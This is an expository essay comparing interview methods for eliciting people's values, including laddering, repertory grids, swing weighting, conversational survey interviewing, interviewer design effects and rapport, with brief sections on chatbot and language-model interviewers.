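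The analysis controlled for how freely each student ticked boxes, so a general habit of agreeing doesn't explain the result. But a student could easily read "leads to" as "goes with", which works in both directions. In *A hard look at hard laddering*, Phillips and Reynolds (2009) examined whether findings against the hierarchy come from studies that broke the original method's assumptions, particularly those that replaced the open conversation with a structured form. They argue that results are less ambiguous when researchers follow those assumptions. Reynolds helped develop laddering, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the point about forms is reasonable.

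Both sides allow that the last answer in a ladder may not be the person's most basic value. The woman with the gym membership might say she wants to stay healthy for her daughter's sake, and also that time with her daughter keeps her healthy. An interviewer who asked only "why" would record whichever came second as the more basic value. Asking the reverse question about each link would take a few more minutes and show which links run both ways.

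### The repertory grid

The American psychologist George Kelly published the repertory grid in 1955 as a way to learn how patients saw the people around them. Kelly thought each person understands the world through a set of contrasts, which he called constructs. A construct has two poles, and its meaning depends on both. One person's opposite of "honest" may be "deceitful", while another's may be "tactful". The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology describes research in which Serbs saw being slaughtered as the only alternative to going to war. An interviewer who assumed the alternative was peace would have misunderstood them.

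The interviewer and the respondent first choose a set of elements to compare, such as people, jobs or ways to spend an evening. The interviewer then presents three at a time and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. In the George Kelly Society's example, someone comparing her mother, her father and herself answers that she and her mother trust people, while her father is always suspicious of their motives. This contrast, "trusting versus suspicious", is called a construct and becomes one row of the grid. When the respondent has no new constructs to offer, she rates every element on each construct, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7.

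Some interviewers ask people to compare two items at a time instead of three. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* describes a therapy client, Daniel, who said that he and his mother were both anxious and gave "relaxed" as the opposite. Comparing his parents, he called his father irresponsible and his mother committed. After nine comparisons he was repeating himself, so the interviewer stopped.

A grid for the woman with the gym membership might look like this. A rating of 1 means the left-hand description fits, and 5 means the right-hand one does.

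| 1 | Gym | Walking to work | Swimming with daughter | Television at home | Ideal | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On my own | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | With my family |
| Strangers watching | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Nobody watching |
| Does nothing for my heart | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | Good for my heart |
| Takes up an evening | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Fits into my day |

The "ideal" column shows what she would like. The interviewer can measure how close each activity comes by adding up the differences between its ratings and the ideal ones. The total is 5 for swimming, 6 for walking, 9 for television and 10 for the gym. The gym has a perfect rating for her heart but is the furthest from her ideal, because she would be alone, in front of strangers, for a whole evening. A questionnaire about the importance of health would not have shown that she minds being in front of strangers.

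The result depends on which elements the interview includes. If the list contained only gyms, the woman would talk about equipment and opening hours. The interviewer also decides which constructs to keep, and the manual advises dropping those irrelevant to the interview's purpose, such as hair colour. This is usually sensible, but the interviewer may drop something that matters to the respondent.

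Constructs are also relative. The Ugandan farmers compared their suppliers in threes too, and they described a large-scale farmer as far away compared with a neighbour but close by compared with a plant nursery. Kilwinger and van Dam add that a person's favourite point may lie between the two poles, so a preference for "close by" doesn't mean that closer is always better. An ideal column records that point, which a record of preferred poles leaves out.

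Grids also work with groups. *A Sociotechnical Framework For Addressing Stigma and Designing Personalized Digital Health Products* (2024) describes a two-hour online workshop in which ten patients built two grids, one on support from other patients and one on support from experts. They compared the options in threes, explained their reasoning for each construct and rated every option from 1 to 5.

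A grid doesn't record how much each row matters to the person. The totals above count all four rows equally, though nobody asked the woman whether she cares about them equally. If the row about her heart counted ten times as much as each of the others, the gym would rank first.

### The decision-analysis interview

Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, argued in the 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking* that people usually choose among the options in front of them, when they should first work out what they want and then look for options that provide it. Keeney's interviewer asks for a wish list, the problems with the present situation, and the best and worst outcomes the person can imagine. The interviewer then asks why each item is important, as in laddering, but does so to separate means from ends. For example, a job seeker may want an office near a station only because it would shorten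 her commute. Her list should then include the shorter commute but not the station, because listing both would count the same advantage twice.

People leave a lot off such lists. In three studies that Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Keeney published in 2008, participants listed their objectives for a decision, then picked the relevant ones from a longer list. Their own lists had missed nearly half of the objectives they later picked, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as the ones they had listed. An interviewer who relies on what people list unprompted will therefore miss much of what they care about, and may do better to offer a list after they have finished their own.

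The next step is to put numbers on the objectives. In the simplest model, the overall value of an option *x* is

U(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here *xᵢ* is how the option performs on objective *i*, such as a salary of $50,000. The function *vᵢ* turns that performance into a score from 0, for the worst level under consideration, to 1, for the best. The weight *wᵢ* is how much the objective counts, and the weights add up to 1. The sum makes sense only if the value of improving on one objective does not depend on how the option performs on the others. This condition might fail if, for example, a shorter journey mattered less to her in a job that let her work on the train.

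Suppose the woman is choosing between jobs with salaries from $40,000 to $60,000 and commutes from 60 minutes down to 20. To obtain her weights, the interviewer can use a procedure called swing weighting:

1. She imagines a job that is worst on both counts, with a salary of $40,000 and a 60-minute commute.
2. She says which one she would rather improve from worst to best. She chooses the salary, and that swing gets 100 points.
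3. She scores the other swing against it. Cutting the commute from 60 minutes to 20 seems half as good to her, so it gets 50 points.
4. The interviewer divides each score by the total of 150. Salary gets a weight of 0.67 and the commute 0.33.

The interviewer also has to find out how the scores rise between the two ends. One way is to ask which salary is halfway in worth between $40,000 and $60,000. If she says $50,000, her value is linear in salary, so each extra dollar is worth the same to her. If the same holds for minutes, a job with $60,000 and a 60-minute commute scores 0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0 = 0.67. A job with $50,000 and a 20-minute commute scores 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 1, which is also 0.67. So her answers imply that 40 minutes off the commute is worth $10,000 a year, or $250 a minute. The interviewer can ask whether she would really find it hard to choose between those two jobs. If she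 clearly prefers one, her scores need revising.

### Weights and ranges

A weight belongs to a range as well as to an objective. Suppose it turns out that no job pays more than $50,000. The salary range is now half as wide, so with linear values that swing is worth 50 of the old points, the same as the commute. Both weights should become 0.5, and a minute is still worth $250. (If she had said that $48,000 was halfway in worth, the first $10,000 would be worth more than half, and salary should keep the larger weight.)

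If she repeats her old scores of 100 and 50 instead, she has in effect cut the price of a minute to $125 without meaning to. This can change which job she should take:

| Job | Score with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights of 0.67 and 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000, 60-minute commute | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| $44,000, 20-minute commute | 0.70 | 0.60 |

People tend to make this mistake. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber reported in 1993 that when they changed the range of an attribute, people adjusted their weights much less than the model requires. Gregory Fischer compared methods in 1995 and found that people adjusted least when they rated importance directly, more with swing weighting, and most when they had to state how much of one attribute they would give up for another. Their answers were more consistent when they had to consider the actual amounts.

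This research suggests that many people hear a question about weights as a general question about what matters in life. But a statement like "Salary matters twice as much as the commute" has no definite meaning until someone says how much salary and how many minutes. Keeney gives the example of a person who says air pollution is three times as important as cost but would not spend billions of dollars to remove a trace of it.

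The way a list divides objectives can also distort their weights. In 1988 Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found that people gave an objective more total weight when the researchers split it into parts. If an interviewer replaced "commute" with "time on the train" and "time on foot", the woman would probably give travel more weight, though nothing about the jobs had changed.

### What each method requires

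| | Laddering | Repertory grid | Decision-analysis interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the person | Can say why something matters, and her reasons lead from means to ends | Judges things by contrasts that apply to all the options | Can compare improvements, and these add up |
| Time | 60 to 75 minutes | Often an hour or more, depending on the number of options | Minutes for two objectives, several meetings for a public project |
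| Main use of human judgement | Getting past blocked answers, knowing when to stop, coding | Choosing the elements, deciding which constructs to keep | Finding missing objectives, checking that they don't overlap, questioning odd weights |

Laddering and the grid are mainly ways to identify values, while swing weighting estimates how much each one counts. An interviewer could therefore use them in sequence, finding objectives with ladders or a grid and then weighting the ones that differ between the options. A ladder by itself gives no indication of whether family life matters more to the respondent than any other value. Swing weights, for their part, cannot reveal that the woman dislikes strangers watching her if nobody has put that on the list. (Interviewers who collect stories of meaningful moments, instead of comparing options, depend less on a list of options.)

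A computer can do much of the routine work. It can choose the next three elements, calculate distances and weights, and point out that the woman has just halved the price of her time. In the 1970s the computer scientist Mildred Shaw wrote PEGASUS, a program that built grids interactively with the user. Laddering was harder to automate because each new question has to follow from an answer in the respondent's own words.

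### Laddering by machine

Tim Rietz and Alexander Maedche built Ladderbot, a text chatbot, as an alternative to written laddering questionnaires. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's announcement, *New Publication in IJHCS* (2022), reports that people who used it gave about twice as many answers, and that these were about 30% longer. That is encouraging if the aim is to keep people talking, but longer answers may simply contain more rationalisation.

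Later systems use language models to write the questions. One, LadderChat, interviewed people about smartwatches. In *LadderTeam*, Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026) added a second language model that monitors the interview and intervenes when the questions become repetitive or go off topic. Their system asks people what is wrong with a computer program they use. They tested it in 216 simulated interviews, in which a script supplied all the user's replies. The script moved on if the interviewer's question followed up on the previous reply, but gave the same unhelpful reply again if the question was generic.

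Almost all the interviews (99.1%) came to a normal end, but only 81.0% reached the last answer in the script. In the rest, the model had usually stopped at an answer partway up. Interviews reached the last answer less often with a script of very short replies (75.9%) than with a reluctant user (86.1%). Aithal and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5, one of the four models they tested as interviewers, sometimes succeeded by asking repetitive questions, which a real person might not have tolerated.

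The test shows that language models can often build on an answer instead of repeating "why". It is only indirect evidence about personal values, because a "value" in LadderTeam is a change that programmers can make, such as adding patients' height and weight to a table. The script also fixed in advance where each ladder ended. With a real person, the interviewer has to judge whether "good family life" is the end of the ladder or there is more to ask.

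Researchers still use human interviewers for open-ended questions of this kind. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) describes a planned study in which an interviewer will ask programmers why they do or don't use AI to check AI-written code. The interviewer will record the chains of reasons during the conversation, and the programmers will then rank their chains by relevance. The ranking partly makes up for the lack of weights in ordinary laddering.

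The designers of one online laddering tool also warned on its help page, *Advanced*, that questions about goals soon lead to core beliefs that people may not want to discuss. A human interviewer can notice this in time, but the designers thought that software could not, so they made the tool stop after two levels. In the wine-cooler interview, that limit would have taken the respondent from a filling drink to not falling asleep, two steps short of family life.

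## What skilled interviewers do, and what departing from a script costs

The wine-cooler interview made progress only when the interviewer stopped asking "why" and tried another question. No list of questions could have specified when to do that. But if interviewers ask each respondent different follow-up questions, researchers can't be sure whether two answers differ because of the people or because of the questions.

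Many interviewers work somewhere between a script and a free conversation. *Interviewing*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, describes the usual arrangement. The interviewer brings a guide of five to ten questions or topics, sometimes with suggested follow-ups, and decides what to do after each answer. Interviewees discuss mostly the same topics but do not always get the same questions.

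### The acts that make up the skill

An observer with a recording could count most of what a skilled interviewer does. The examples here are about the woman with the neglected gym membership.

| Act | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "How do you decide what to do after work?" | Lets her choose the topic and the words |
| Neutral probe | "Can you say more about that?" | Gets detail without suggesting an answer |
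| Request for an episode | "When did you last plan to go and then stay away?" | Gets an event instead of a theory about herself |
| Reflection | "You felt watched." | Shows her how the interviewer has understood her |
| Summary offered for correction | "I've heard two reasons so far. What have I got wrong?" | Catches mistakes before they enter the record |
| Silence | Waiting a few seconds after she stops | Gives her time to go beyond her first answer |
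| Noticing a contradiction | "You're home by six, but you also said you never have time." | Finds an explanation that needs another look |

Asking about specific episodes is especially useful for questions about values, because people report events more reliably than the causes of their actions. The textbook *Sociology research methods* suggests probes such as "Can you tell me the last time that happened?" for respondents who speak only in generalities.

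Skilled interviewers also notice how people answer. Conrad, in *Conversational Interviewing*, summarises a 2012 study in which respondents who hesitated or looked away while answering were more likely to change their answer later. A telephone interviewer can still hear the hesitation, but typed answers show neither.

Suppose the woman says, "I should go more, but I never have time." A weak interviewer replies, "So work comes first for you?" She supposes it does. The interviewer notes that she puts her career above her health, and moves on without asking what she meant by having no time. The interviewer's question supplied the explanation, and she accepted it because it sounded reasonable.

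A skilled interviewer waits a moment, then asks about the last time she meant to go. She says it was Thursday. Her sister had taken her daughter for the evening, and she got as far as the gym's car park, but she saw a row of people on treadmills through the window and drove home. The interviewer says, "You had the evening free, and something about going in stopped you." She says it's silly, but she hates people looking at her. The interviewer reminds her that she had blamed a lack of time, and she admits she tells everyone that. The interviewer asks, "So you'd exercise if there were no audience?" She says that's not quite right, because she doesn't mind her daughter watching, and they often swim together.

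The second conversation takes a few minutes longer and produces a different result, with no evidence that she ranks her career above her health. Her explanation could still be wrong, since she may just have been tired on Thursday and thought of a better reason afterwards. But because it is about a particular evening, the interviewer can ask whether it also fits other evenings.

### Criteria for a good interview

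Small and Calarco's *Qualitative Literacy* (2022) proposes judging interview research partly by cognitive empathy, the degree to which the researcher understands how people see the world and themselves. According to a passage quoted in Karim's course slides of the same name, a researcher with this understanding can explain where a person's view came from, anticipate her views on other matters, and convince her that she has been understood. Anticipating her views is a harder test than convincing her, because the choice-blindness experiments showed that people readily accept a wrong account of their own views.

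Another criterion is palpability, which means that the evidence is concrete. Karim's slides include a practice interview with a mother, Gina, who says she worries about her child's safety "a lot" and certainly more than her partner does. She adds that they have different ideas about what is safe. The interviewer then asks which of them is more concerned, and so gets another generalisation. A question about their last disagreement might have shown what each was afraid of.

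Small and Calarco also look for follow-up, which means collecting more data to answer questions that came up during the research. If the woman mentions in the last five minutes of the interview that she was being watched, a good researcher might ask for a second interview. They also consider whether researchers show the differences among the people they studied and understand how their own identity affected what people told them.

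Skilled interviewing takes time. Small and Calarco compare a study that interviews 120 people for an hour each with one that interviews 40 people four times each, for three hours at a time. The second study has fewer people but produces 480 hours of conversation, four times as many as the first. They consider long contact necessary for good work, but Anria (2023), in *Qualitative Literacy*, a review of the book, doubts that more contact always helps, since a researcher can be overwhelmed by detail. Anria also notes that the criteria offer little help in checking people's accounts against other evidence. Because a vivid and detailed interview can still be wrong, this is a serious gap for anyone who wants to act on the results.

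The criteria detect something that simpler measures miss. In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues, 2023), 399 people talked to chatbots, some of them built on the language models of the time. Their answers were good by established measures such as relevance and clarity, but rarely contained a specific motive or a personal example.

### Scoring reflections

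Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit, such as heavy drinking. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2014) gives a detailed method for scoring the interviewer. A trained coder listens to a random 20 minutes of a recording, counts certain acts, and gives four overall scores, each from 1 to 5.

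Coders distinguish simple reflections, which add little to what the client said, from complex ones, which add substantial meaning or emphasis. In one of the manual's examples, a client is angry that a woman on the same insurance has had her third speeding ticket in three months. "You're furious about this" counts as simple and "This is the last straw for you" as complex. A coder who can't decide marks the reflection as simple. A counsellor who gives several reflections in a row before the client speaks again gets credit for only one.

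Coders count a counsellor's remark as a reflection only if it is phrased as a statement. They code "You're having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants" as a complex reflection, but "Are you having a hard time...?" as a question.

One of the overall scores is for empathy. A counsellor who only collects facts gets a 1, and one who accurately understands what the client has said, but little more, gets a 4. To get a 5, the counsellor must also grasp what the client means but has not yet said. Moyers and colleagues distinguish empathy from warmth and sympathy, so a kind counsellor who misunderstands people would score badly.

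Counting complex reflections does not measure their accuracy. In another example, a client says, "I just can't keep using like this", and the counsellor answers, "You're certain you don't ever want to use heroin again. Is that right?" The coder records a complex reflection and a question, although the client mentioned neither certainty nor giving up for ever. The closing question lets the client object, which is why an interviewer who adds meaning should always ask for correction. A counsellor who keeps misreading people is supposed to receive a lower empathy score, so anyone who borrows the method needs both the count and the empathy score.

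Two of the other overall scores would be harmful in an interview about values, because they reward counsellors for strengthening what clients say in favour of change and weakening what they say in favour of staying as they are. This makes sense in a clinic where a patient has come to stop drinking. But the woman may have good reasons for spending her evenings at home, and an interviewer trained this way would steer her away from them. A designer could keep the reflections and the empathy scale and drop these two scores.

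### Whether the skill can be taught

Beckman, Forsberg and colleagues (2017), in *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils*, randomly assigned 174 nurses, social workers, doctors and other staff to one of two kinds of training. Everyone attended a workshop lasting two to three and a half days. Half were also offered six monthly telephone sessions, in which a supervisor went through a recording of their work and practised specific skills with them. Actors played the patients in the recordings. The table shows the share of each group that met the usual beginner standards six months after the workshop.

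| Beginner's standard | Workshop only | Workshop and supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Average overall score of at least 3.5 | 40% | 61% |
| At least one reflection per question | 30% | 47% |
| At least half of questions open | 48% | 68% |
| At least 40% of reflections complex | 50% | 77% |
| At least 90% of scored acts fit the method | 29% | 47% |

Before the workshop, fewer than one in five had met the standard for overall scores, so both kinds of training seem to have helped. Yet a majority of the supervised group passed only three of the five standards for beginners.

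The results probably overstate the benefits of the training. Only 15% of invited staff took part, and more than a quarter of those dropped out. The coders were also the supervisors, so they knew who had received supervision. A single 20-minute recording is also a rough measure. Right after the workshop, before any supervision, 78% of one group and 55% of the other met the standard for complex reflections, although the researchers had formed the groups at random.

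Other studies suggest that people learn the skill slowly. Beckman and colleagues cite a review of 20 studies, of which only two had at least three quarters of trainees reach a beginner's level. Both studies continued training until people were competent. In *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills*, Forsberg, Forsberg and colleagues (2010) followed three counsellors on a Swedish telephone line for smokers. The counsellors' average skill rose over two and a half years of continuous supervision.

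### Whether it makes a difference

In *Proficiency in Motivational Interviewing among Nurses in Child Health Services*, Beckman and colleagues summarise research that found motivational interviewing has small to medium effects on behaviour, with the strongest evidence for addiction. The effects vary widely, for reasons that are not fully explained. They add that it is unclear how skilled a counsellor must be to make a difference to clients. A change in a client's drinking also doesn't show that the counsellor understood what the client valued.

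Trials with seriously ill patients come closer to that question. Ariadne Labs, a health research centre in Boston, developed the Serious Illness Conversation Guide, a short list of questions for clinicians to ask. The questions cover what patients understand about their illness, their goals if their health gets worse, their fears, the abilities they can't imagine living without, and how much they would go through for more time. Rachelle Bernacki, Joanna Paladino and colleagues tested the guide with 91 cancer clinicians and 278 patients in a trial published in 2019. One group of clinicians received the guide, training in its use and reminders to hold the conversation, while the other worked as usual.

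The guide led to more and earlier recorded conversations. Among patients who died, 89% of those in the guide group had a recorded conversation about values or goals, compared with 44% in the other group. The first recorded conversation took place a median of 143 days before death, compared with 71. After 14 weeks, 5% of patients in the guide group had moderate or severe anxiety, compared with 10% in the other group, and the difference lasted to 24 weeks. Depression also improved, but the improvement did not last.

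However, the trial found no significant difference in its two main outcomes, whether patients' care matched their goals and how peaceful they felt near the end of life. The researchers could assess these for only 64 patients, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result may also mean that a good record isn't enough, because other doctors have to read it and be able to act on it.

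Training can fail at an earlier stage too. In 2013 J. Randall Curtis and colleagues reported a trial in which 472 trainee doctors and nurse practitioners either practised difficult conversations with simulated patients or had their usual education. Real patients and families rated the two groups' communication about the same, and the trained group's patients had slightly worse depression scores. Christopher Manz and colleagues found in 2020 that cancer clinicians who had learned to use the Serious Illness Conversation Guide seldom used it. When the researchers sent them prompts naming patients at high risk of dying, the share of those patients' visits with a documented conversation rose from about 4% to 15%. Busy clinicians may find it harder to remember to ask than to ask well, and an automated interviewer would not need reminding.

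### The same words or the same meaning

Survey researchers have debated for decades whether interviewers should use such skills. In 1990, Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione argued for a strict script, so that differences between answers would reflect differences between people rather than differences in what they were asked. Under this approach, interviewers read each question exactly as written. If a respondent doesn't understand it, the interviewer may repeat it or say something neutral, such as "Whatever it means to you." The interviewer may not explain it, because an explanation might suggest an answer and other respondents would not have heard it.

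Suchman and Jordan (1990), in *Interactional troubles in face-to-face survey interviews*, objected that a scripted interview relies on ordinary conversation while suppressing crucial parts of it. In ordinary conversation, people who aren't sure they mean the same thing keep talking until they are. *Survey interviews as talk in interaction* discusses their article and argues that researchers cannot remove or neutralise these features of an interview.

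The American government's employment survey asks whether people had more than one job last week. Someone who babysits for three families may wonder whether that counts as one job or three. Officially it is one, but an interviewer who keeps strictly to the script can't tell her so. She may therefore interpret the question differently from other respondents, even though they all hear the same words.

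Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad tested the two approaches in an experiment published in 1997. *How Interviewers’ Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* describes how 22 professional interviewers telephoned people who answered questions about invented households, so that the researchers knew the correct answers. Half of the cases were straightforward, and half were complicated. In one complicated case, a floor plan showed a room with a single bathroom fixture, and the respondent had to say how many half bathrooms the house had. (The official definition requires two fixtures.) Half of the interviewers followed a strict script. The others read out the same questions but could then say whatever would help the respondent understand them.

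| | Strict script | Free to clarify |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, straightforward cases | 97% | 98% |
| Correct answers, complicated cases | 28% | 87% |
| Median length of interview | 3.4 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

Clarification tripled the accuracy of answers in the complicated cases and made no difference in the others, but it also more than tripled the length of the interview. The interviewers were new to the definitions, and some read long ones aloud in full, so practice might reduce the extra time. Their explicit guidance contained an error only 7% of the time, and respondents still answered correctly in more than half of those cases.

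Half of the cases were complicated by design, and real life might be simpler. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, therefore interviewed 227 Americans twice about their own homes and purchases. The first interview always followed a strict script. People changed 11% of their answers when the second interview was also strict, and 22% when the second interviewer could clarify the questions. The changes were mostly improvements. When people listed the purchases behind their answers, 57% of the items fitted the official definitions in strict interviews, compared with 95% when the interviewer could clarify. One respondent said in both interviews that five people lived in her home. When the second interviewer explained that students living away did not count, she remembered her sister at college and changed her answer to four.

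In a sample of transcribed interviews, respondents asked for clarification on 6 of 165 questions, but interviewers gave it on 143. People who misunderstand a question usually don't realize it, so an interviewer who explains only on request will miss most misunderstandings. But Mittereder, Durow and colleagues (2018) found in *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing* that interviewers also clarified when nothing suggested confusion, which wastes time.

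Strict scripts are hard to enforce, so in practice interviewers often depart from them without being trained to do it well. *Quantitative conversations* (Bell, Fahmy and Gordon, 2014) analysed recordings of 23 interviews from a British poverty survey whose interviewers were supposed to change nothing. The interviewers read only 55% of 1,635 questions exactly as written, though most of the changes were harmless. More worryingly, 48% of their probes suggested an answer, and 21% of their clarifications were inadequate. They were experienced and knew they were being recorded.

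All of these experiments measured accuracy against an official definition, such as a statistics office's definition of a half bathroom. There is no official definition of what the woman means by "health", so she has to explain the word to the interviewer instead of the interviewer explaining it to her. The experiments support letting interviewers ask for that explanation, because they show how often two people use a plain word differently without noticing. They don't show how to compare her answer with that of someone who means something else by health. For that, an interviewer could let both people define the word and then ask each of them the same concrete question, such as whether they would take a longer commute to avoid a stressful job.

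### What interviewers cost in precision

Interviewers with more freedom may also differ more from one another. Suppose 20 interviewers conduct 50 interviews each, and one asks questions in a way that makes people sound more family-minded. That interviewer's 50 sets of answers will all shift in the same direction, so they give researchers less information than 50 independent sets would.

To measure the loss, write each answer as the average for the whole population, plus an error shared by everyone who had the same interviewer, plus whatever is particular to the respondent. Let *r* be the share of the total variance that comes from the interviewers' errors, and let *m* be the number of interviews each one does. If the total variance is σ², the variance of the overall average from *k* interviewers is

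rσ²/k + (1 − r)σ²/(km) = (σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The first factor on the right is what *km* independent answers would give. The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term from the statistician Leslie Kish. With *m* = 50 and *r* = 0.02, it is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The 1,000 interviews therefore carry only as much information as about 505 independent ones, even though interviewers account for 2% of the variance. If 100 interviewers did 10 interviews each, the design effect would be 1.18, and the 1,000 interviews would be equivalent to about 847 independent ones.

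Advocates of strict scripts have feared that clarification would increase *r*. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects*, tested this in a national face-to-face survey and found that clarification rarely increased *r* much. Any slight increase was too small to cancel the gain from better answers.

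As a rough calculation, suppose half the population would truthfully answer yes to a question. With 1,000 independent answers, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and a design effect of 1.98 raises it to 2.2. If a strict script leads enough people to misunderstand the question that the result is off by 5 points, removing that error improves accuracy far more than the lost precision reduces it. A survey organisation can also recover the lost precision by hiring more interviewers, whereas conducting more interviews with a misleading question reduces the standard error but leaves the 5-point error in place.

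### One interviewer for everyone

An AI interviewer could hold all 1,000 conversations. This would remove differences between interviewers, but all the conversations would share one interviewer's error, so *m* is 1,000. If the model's error is about as large as a typical human interviewer's, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.02 = 20.98, and the 1,000 interviews are worth about 48 independent ones. Even a million interviews would be worth no more than 50, because the equivalent number of independent interviews can't exceed 1/*r*.

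The researchers could not detect this in their data, because estimating *r* requires comparing the averages of different interviewers who each talked to a random group of people, and here there is only one average. In the yes-or-no example, software that treated the answers as independent would report a standard error of 1.6 points when the real uncertainty was about 7. Suppose 60% of respondents tell the AI interviewer that family matters more to them than work. Perhaps 60% of the population think so, or perhaps 50% do and the model's way of following up adds ten points. Both possibilities produce the same data, so the shared error is a bias that further interviews with the same model cannot reveal.

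A model's *r* could differ from 0.02. It might be lower, since a model doesn't get tired or take a dislike to anyone, or higher, if training gave it a strong tendency to steer people towards certain answers. If the model's error raises everyone's answers by the same amount, it cancels out when researchers compare two cities or two years, provided that the developer hasn't changed the model in between. The error doesn't cancel out if the model probes older people differently from younger ones.

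Researchers can detect the error only through an outside comparison. They might randomly assign some respondents to human interviewers, or to other models with differently worded instructions, and compare the averages. Agreement between two models would be weaker evidence than agreement between a model and human interviewers, because models trained on much the same text may share tendencies.

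## Rapport and what people are willing to disclose

The woman with the gym membership had told everyone she had no time to exercise, but she told one interviewer that she hated people looking at her. Good questions helped, but she also had to be willing to tell a stranger something embarrassing. Interviewers tend to credit rapport for such moments, and practical guides usually treat it as essential. The research is much less settled, and some of it suggests that people are more candid when there is no one to build rapport with, which would be an advantage for an AI interviewer.

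### What rapport is and how researchers measure it

In 1990 Linda Tickle-Degnen and Robert Rosenthal divided rapport into three components. Mutual attentiveness means that each person concentrates on the other, positivity means friendliness and goodwill, and coordination means that the conversation feels balanced and questions and answers follow one another smoothly. An interview can have one of these without the others. A cheerful interviewer who keeps talking over people shows positivity without coordination, and a good emergency doctor may be attentive and easy to follow without being warm.

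Horsfall, Eikelenboom and colleagues (2021) note in *The Effect of Rapport on Data Quality in Face-to-Face Interviews* that interviewers often build rapport through things such as sympathetic remarks, compliments or jokes, even when they have to follow a strict script. Interviewers tend to damage rapport when they complain about the survey or talk too much about themselves.

Researchers don't agree on how to measure rapport. Some ask the interviewer afterwards how the conversation went, and others ask the respondent. Some count laughter and digressions in recordings, or look at eye contact. One study used how well the respondent knew the interviewer from earlier rounds of the same survey. These can't all measure the same thing, since people also laugh when they are nervous, and they may know an interviewer well without liking her. Eye contact also can't be measured in interviews by email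 or text.

### Why rapport could help or harm

Bell and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement about how rapport affects answers. Holbrook and colleagues argue that it motivates people to engage more deeply with the questions and answer thoughtfully and honestly. Weiss, who studied interviews with mothers on welfare in the 1960s, argues that rapport makes people want to please the interviewer, which distorts their answers, especially on sensitive subjects. Social desirability bias is survey researchers' term for the tendency to give answers that make one look good.

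Both effects could occur in the same conversation. If the woman likes her interviewer, she may try harder to remember what happened on Thursday, and for the same reason she may leave out that she snapped at her daughter before going out. Her answers would be more detailed but less honest, and a single quality score would not show this.

Rapport can affect the interviewer too. Horsfall and colleagues describe a doctoral thesis by Ana Lucía Córdova Cazar on an American survey of how people spend their time. Higher rapport went with more complete answers and longer interviews, but respondents added less detail, and Córdova Cazar suspected that interviewers had avoided probing so as not to spoil the mood. (The finding about completeness is partly circular, because the number of answers was one of the signs she used to measure rapport.)

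### A large Dutch test

Horsfall and colleagues looked for both effects in the first round of a long-running Dutch study of depression and anxiety. Forty-seven trained interviewers questioned 2,897 people aged 18 to 65, most of whom had current or past depression or anxiety disorders. Sessions took four hours on average and covered subjects such as childhood trauma and suicidal behaviour. Afterwards, the interviewer and the respondent each rated how pleasant the session had been. The researchers scored rapport as high if both called it pleasant and as low otherwise. Rapport was high in 83% of the interviews.

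In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the answer was less common when rapport was high. The percentages are approximate, calculated from the odds ratios and the totals for the whole sample.

| | Odds ratio | Low rapport | High rapport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left two or more of 678 questions unanswered | 0.80 | 32% | 27% |
| Doesn't always have enough money for food | 0.65 | 13% | 9% |
| Doesn't have enough money at the end of the month | 0.62 | 16% | 11% |
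| Has had serious financial difficulties | 0.70 | 30% | 23% |
| Has had dealings with the police or courts over a misdemeanour | 0.72 | 21% | 16% |

People in the high-rapport group therefore skipped fewer questions, as Holbrook would expect, and admitted to fewer embarrassing things, as Weiss would. The researchers also compared what people had written about their drinking on a form at home with what they told the interviewer. Rapport made no significant difference to how closely the two answers matched. That result is weak evidence about honesty, because few people keep count of their drinks, and someone who reports half the true number both times still gives matching answers.

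Horsfall and colleagues took the answers to the four sensitive questions as a sign that people with good rapport were protecting it by withholding their troubles. But they had no bank or police records to check the answers against, and the high-rapport group may have had fewer troubles. Depression, for example, makes a four-hour interview less pleasant and often goes with money problems, and the researchers adjusted for age, gender and education but not for depression. Respondents also handed their rating of the interview back to the interviewer. Someone anxious to please would be likely to rate the interview as pleasant and not to mention trouble with the police, whether or not there was rapport.

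### Evidence that points both ways

Brady West and Annelies Blom reviewed eight earlier studies of rapport and the quality of answers. Five found worse answers where rapport was higher, and three found no relationship. This is weaker support for Weiss than it appears, because the eight studies didn't really test the same idea. Their measures of rapport ranged from interviewers' ratings to laughter, and their measures of quality ranged from missing answers to agreement with existing records.

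In an experiment that Hanyu Sun, Frederick Conrad and Frauke Kreuter published in 2021, respondents who felt more rapport disclosed more on highly sensitive questions, and rapport was unrelated to how many questions they skipped. Horsfall's team found roughly the reverse on both points.

The two results may be compatible if the effect depends on how sensitive the question is. People may say nothing about the worst things in their lives until they trust the listener. Running short of money is easier to mention but also easier to hide, so the wish to look good in front of a pleasant stranger may determine whether they admit it. This is a guess, and the studies differ in too many other ways to test it by comparing them.

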